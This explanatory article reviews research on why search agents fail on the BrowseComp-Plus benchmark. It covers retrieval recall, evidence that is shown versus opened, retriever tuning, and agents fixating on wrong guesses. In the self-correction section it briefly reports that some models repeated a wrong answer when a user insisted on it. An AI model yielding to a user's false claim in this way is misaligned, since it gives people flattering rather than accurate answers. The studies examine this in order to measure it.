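On the open web, researchers rarely know whether an agent could have found the evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of documents. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and whose three authors include an assistant professor in West Bengal and another person with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. The clues never mention bread,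 so an agent has to find candidate publications and check their authors.

The questions came from an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and looked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, searching for missing ones and marking the supporting text. The researchers dropped questions without complete evidence and added distractors from Google searches on parts of each question. The final collection has 100,195 documents averaging about 5,200 words each.

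Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents. About 2.9 of these are answer documents ("gold" in the benchmark's terminology), which contain the answer itself. For the bread question, the publication's own page is an answer document, while a staff page that gives an author's job is only evidence. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that the collection is small compared with what search agents normally face, which can make the evidence easier to find.

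### Evidence that never appears in the results

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on these questions with the same retriever and tools. Each search returned five results of up to 512 tokens each, and the agents could open any document in full. In the table, recall is the average share of a question's answer documents that appeared in the results.

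| Agent | Correct | Recall of answer documents | Median searches | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |

For five of the agents, no answer document ever appeared in the search results in 52% to 64% of failed runs. For Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%. These shares include runs that ended without an answer, often because the context was full. Excluding those runs lowers the share from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi.

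On 366 questions, some agents found an answer document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Finding the document may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and find the document that way. Knowledge from training could therefore improve both the search and the answer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these effects.

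Recall differed by almost 27 points between the best and worst agents. They all used the same retriever, so the difference must come from the agents, mainly from their queries. Searching more didn't help, since gpt-oss-120b found the least even though it searched the most. It also repeated nearly the same query on 5% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 almost never did.

Agents also fail by committing to a wrong guess. One question asked for the official bird of a state, with clues about its population growth, its governor's marriage and a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. They made almost the same number of searches (38 and 37). On another question, Kimi kept trying new guesses for 90 searches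 and failed, while GLM identified a key person early and succeeded.

The retriever matters as well as the query, but this experiment couldn't show that because it never changed the retriever. When Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding retriever, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. A better retriever may find the evidence even when the query is poor.

Agents found about half of the useful evidence they would find in 25 searches within the first five. Their wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as their correct ones, partly because an agent keeps searching when it hasn't found the answer. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that the agents still gave the same answers when stopped early.

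To estimate what better retrieval could achieve, the researchers gave GPT-4o the evidence documents and no search tools. It answered 87.5% of questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. The 28-point difference reflects both better evidence and a different model reading it. GPT-4o did about as well with only the answer documents (87.4%), so it seems to have rarely needed the evidence for the other clues. An agent needs that evidence to tell the right candidate from the wrong ones, so this oracle test is easier than the agent's task.

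Liu and colleagues also count a document as found if it appears among the five results, whether or not the agent opens it. A 512-token preview covers less than a tenth of an average document, and the agents typically opened only one to three documents per question. Some errors counted as failures to use evidence may therefore have occurred because the agent didn't open the document.

### Returned, shown and opened

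Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, measured these steps separately. Their agent has three tools:

1. Search runs a BM25 query, stores up to 1,000 results and shows excerpts from the top five.
2. Browse shows excerpts from further down the stored list.
3. Read opens part of a document.

The table shows the share of evidence documents that reached each stage. A document counts as returned if it appears anywhere in a stored list.

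| Model | Correct | Returned | Shown | Opened or cited | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.1% | 94.5% | 67.9% | 55.2% | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 31.8 |

Searches by GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 returned nearly the same share of the evidence (returned recall), but the models' accuracy differed by 28 points. Returned recall is a very loose measure when each search can return up to 1,000 results. Haiku's 32 searches could return up to 32,000 results for one question, equal to almost a third of the collection, although many would be repeats.

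The other columns don't predict accuracy reliably either. Opus 4.7 retrieved and opened less of the evidence than Haiku, yet scored 15 points higher. An agent doesn't need every evidence document if it can find the right answer in one of them, and a stronger model may have learned some of the facts in training. So the drop from 94.7% of the evidence returned to 58.9% opened or cited doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 lost 36 points of accuracy.

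According to Hsu and colleagues, Opus scored lower than GPT-5.5 because it committed to weak guesses. In the cases they examined, Opus kept searching for variations on a poor candidate, while GPT-5.5 went back to the original clues. The five-minute limit may also have affected the models differently, since the system blocked all tools after three and a half minutes.

With GPT-5.4, raising the number of stored results from five to 1,000 increased the share of evidence returned from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown never rose above 74.7%. The models browsed past the top five results less than once per question.

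This explains much of the apparent disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Suppose the answer document is 40th in the list and the agent looks only at the top five. Liu and colleagues would count the document as never found, a retrieval failure, while Hsu and colleagues would count it as returned but not shown, a failure to browse. When Hsu and colleagues stored only five results, searches returned 70.5% of the evidence, close to the 47% to 70% that Liu and colleagues' agents found within 25 searches. The builder could fix the problem with a better query, a reranker that moves the document into the top five, or an agent that looks further down the list.

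The retriever, BM25, has two constants whose usual values suit short passages, but these documents are long. Changing the constants raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions. The researchers chose the new values using 100 questions from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, use a stricter measure that counts an evidence document only if some of its text entered the agent's context. They ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano with several search interfaces. With ordinary BM25 results, it answered 30.5% of questions correctly, and text from 36.5% of the evidence documents entered its context. With PI-SERINI's three tools, the figures were 62.7% and 55.4%. The systems differ in more than their interfaces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate tools.

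Their own interface, IndexAct, goes further by separating searching from reading. The agent can combine conditions, such as a name and a nearby place, and sees only the number of matching documents until it asks for their text. It reached 73.5% accuracy and 60.7% coverage of the evidence. In a separate test, adding automatic previews lowered accuracy from 74% to 70% and coverage from 63.9% to 52.5%. The agent made fewer calls with previews, perhaps because an early clue led it to answer before checking the others.

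An agent can see text from an evidence document but miss the part it needs. An agent that searched the files with terminal commands saw text from only 43.6% of the evidence documents but scored 63.0%, while one with an embedding retriever saw text from 54.4% and scored 48.2%. Terminal commands let an agent read the lines around a match, which may be more useful than a fixed excerpt.

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) improves the excerpts an agent sees without retraining the agent. The system retrieves 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens and uses a ColBERT-style reranker to choose ten. It divides each into about 20 overlapping segments and shows the agent only the one that best matches the query. If the segment looks promising, the agent can request the surrounding text. To save space, repeated segments appear only as short references. CORE had higher accuracy and evidence recall than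 two other open-source systems with all three models and on all three benchmarks tested, including one with 553 million documents.

### When the passage is already in the context

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested how a model answers once it has the evidence. They took BrowseComp-Plus questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory and gave it up to 3,000 words from the evidence documents, always including the passage with the answer. In some versions, the conversation also contained the model's own wrong answer, either as a confident reply from the assistant or as a claim that the user insisted was right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

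| Model | No earlier answer | Confident wrong answer from the assistant | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models could nearly always answer once they had the passage, and their own earlier mistake hardly affected them. Nemotron lost 16 points of accuracy and often repeated the wrong answer. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b also lost accuracy, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The insistent wording also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the results don't isolate the effect of the user's certainty.

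Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and intervened at different steps, using about 25 questions per model. Each search listed five pages with 500-character previews, and the agents had up to 20 rounds of tool use. Without help, the answer page appeared in the search results in 31% to 44% of runs, depending on the model and on whether the conversation contained the model's wrong answer.

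Putting the answer page at the top of the first search's results guaranteed that agents saw it listed, but they opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though the confidence interval for Nemotron's gain included zero.

Putting the decisive passage directly into the context helped much more than ranking its page first. Compared with an irrelevant passage in the same place, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. The agent no longer has to open the page, find the right part or get past the tool's limit of 6,000 characters per page, so the difference between the two methods can't be attributed only to agents failing to open the page.

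Nemotron used all 20 rounds and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs, even though the passage was in its context from the start. When it had the same passages but no search tool, it answered 89% of the questions correctly. The tool seems to have made it keep searching for something it already had. The scoring rule rejected answers in bold type, but this explains only a few of Nemotron's failures.

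In a separate test on 100 questions, the researchers increased the number of results per search from five to 20. Recall of the answer documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (confidence interval −5 to 6). The longer lists in PI-SERINI likewise improved search results without clearly improving the answers.

### Keeping track of what is still missing

An agent can also lose track of what it was looking for. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* gives the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. It would then miss the passages about Douglass, which a better query would have found.

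The paper separates evidence that no query could have retrieved from evidence the agent never searched for. Proving that a passage could not be retrieved would require trying every possible query, which is impossible. But if the same retriever finds the passage after the agent's search strategy changes, then the passage was retrievable all along.

ExecutionRAG, the system in the paper, changes the strategy by keeping a list of open sub-questions:

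1. It runs an initial search and uses the results to write the list.
2. It picks an open sub-question and searches for it.
3. The model records the supporting passages and decides whether they answer the sub-question.
4. It answers the original question when nothing on the list is open, or gives a partial answer when it reaches the search limit.

The list cut missing-evidence errors on MuSiQue from 382 to 234, but total errors fell only from 551 to 533. Reasoning errors rose from about 50 to 140, and refusals rose from about 40 to 70.

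Some of this shift comes from the labels. If ExecutionRAG marks a sub-question as answered before it has the needed passage, the error counts as a reasoning error. The comparison system has no list of sub-questions, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. If all of ExecutionRAG's reasoning errors were of this kind, about 370 of its errors would involve missing evidence. The true improvement in retrieval is therefore between a very small number and the reported 148 cases.

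The list helped more on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with about the same amount of retrieved text. The list nearly doubled the cost per question on MuSiQue. The model still decides when a sub-question is settled, so separately checking whether the evidence is sufficient might prevent some of the premature answers.

### Searching or confirming a guess

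An agent can do well on a search benchmark by guessing the answer from memory and searching only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by removing all the evidence documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Without a search tool, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%.

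The models could therefore produce some correct answers that they no longer gave after an unsuccessful search. So the agents in Liu and colleagues' study that found no answer document may have had relevant knowledge despite their 2.2% accuracy. The drop isn't necessarily a fault, though, because a model that is supposed to rely on evidence should decline to answer when it finds none. The scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

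More than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the models' own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. This can be a good way to search. For example, Kimi K2.6 found Idaho by generating candidate states and checking each one. More worryingly, when a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

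To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The rankings also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of the 11 on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

People using web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp, so the new ones don't seem to be harder to research. Memory probably accounts for much of the difference in the models' scores, both by supplying answers and by helping an agent choose good queries and recognise the right document. Agents that search private or very recent documents will therefore probably be less accurate than a benchmark of older public facts suggests.

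### Finding the step that failed

Pagadala and colleagues propose checking retrieval, delivery, use and completion separately. Dividing delivery into what the agent saw listed and what it opened, as Hsu and colleagues do, gives a builder five checks to make in order:

| Step | What to check | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | Is a needed document anywhere in the results? | The queries, the index or the retriever |
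| Shown | Did the agent see it listed, with a useful excerpt? | The reranker, the excerpts or the number of results shown |
| Opened | Did the passage with the evidence enter the context? | The reading tool, its length limit or the instructions on when to open a page |
| Used | With that passage in the context, is the answer right? | The reader model, or wrong answers left in the conversation |
| Answered | Did the run end with an answer the user can read? | The stopping rule, the search limit or the answer format |

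Each check should cover every document needed to answer the question. In a company's collection, it should count only those the user has permission to read. Running the same questions without search also shows which ones the model could have answered from memory.

A builder can see from the logs where a run went wrong, but not whether fixing that step would be enough. The builder can test this by rerunning the failed questions with the needed document at the top of the results, then with the passage already in the context, and finally with the passage and no search tool. If accuracy rises only when the passage is in the context, better ranking alone won't solve the problem. If it rises further when the search tool is removed, as it did for Nemotron, the agent also needs a better rule for when to stop searching.
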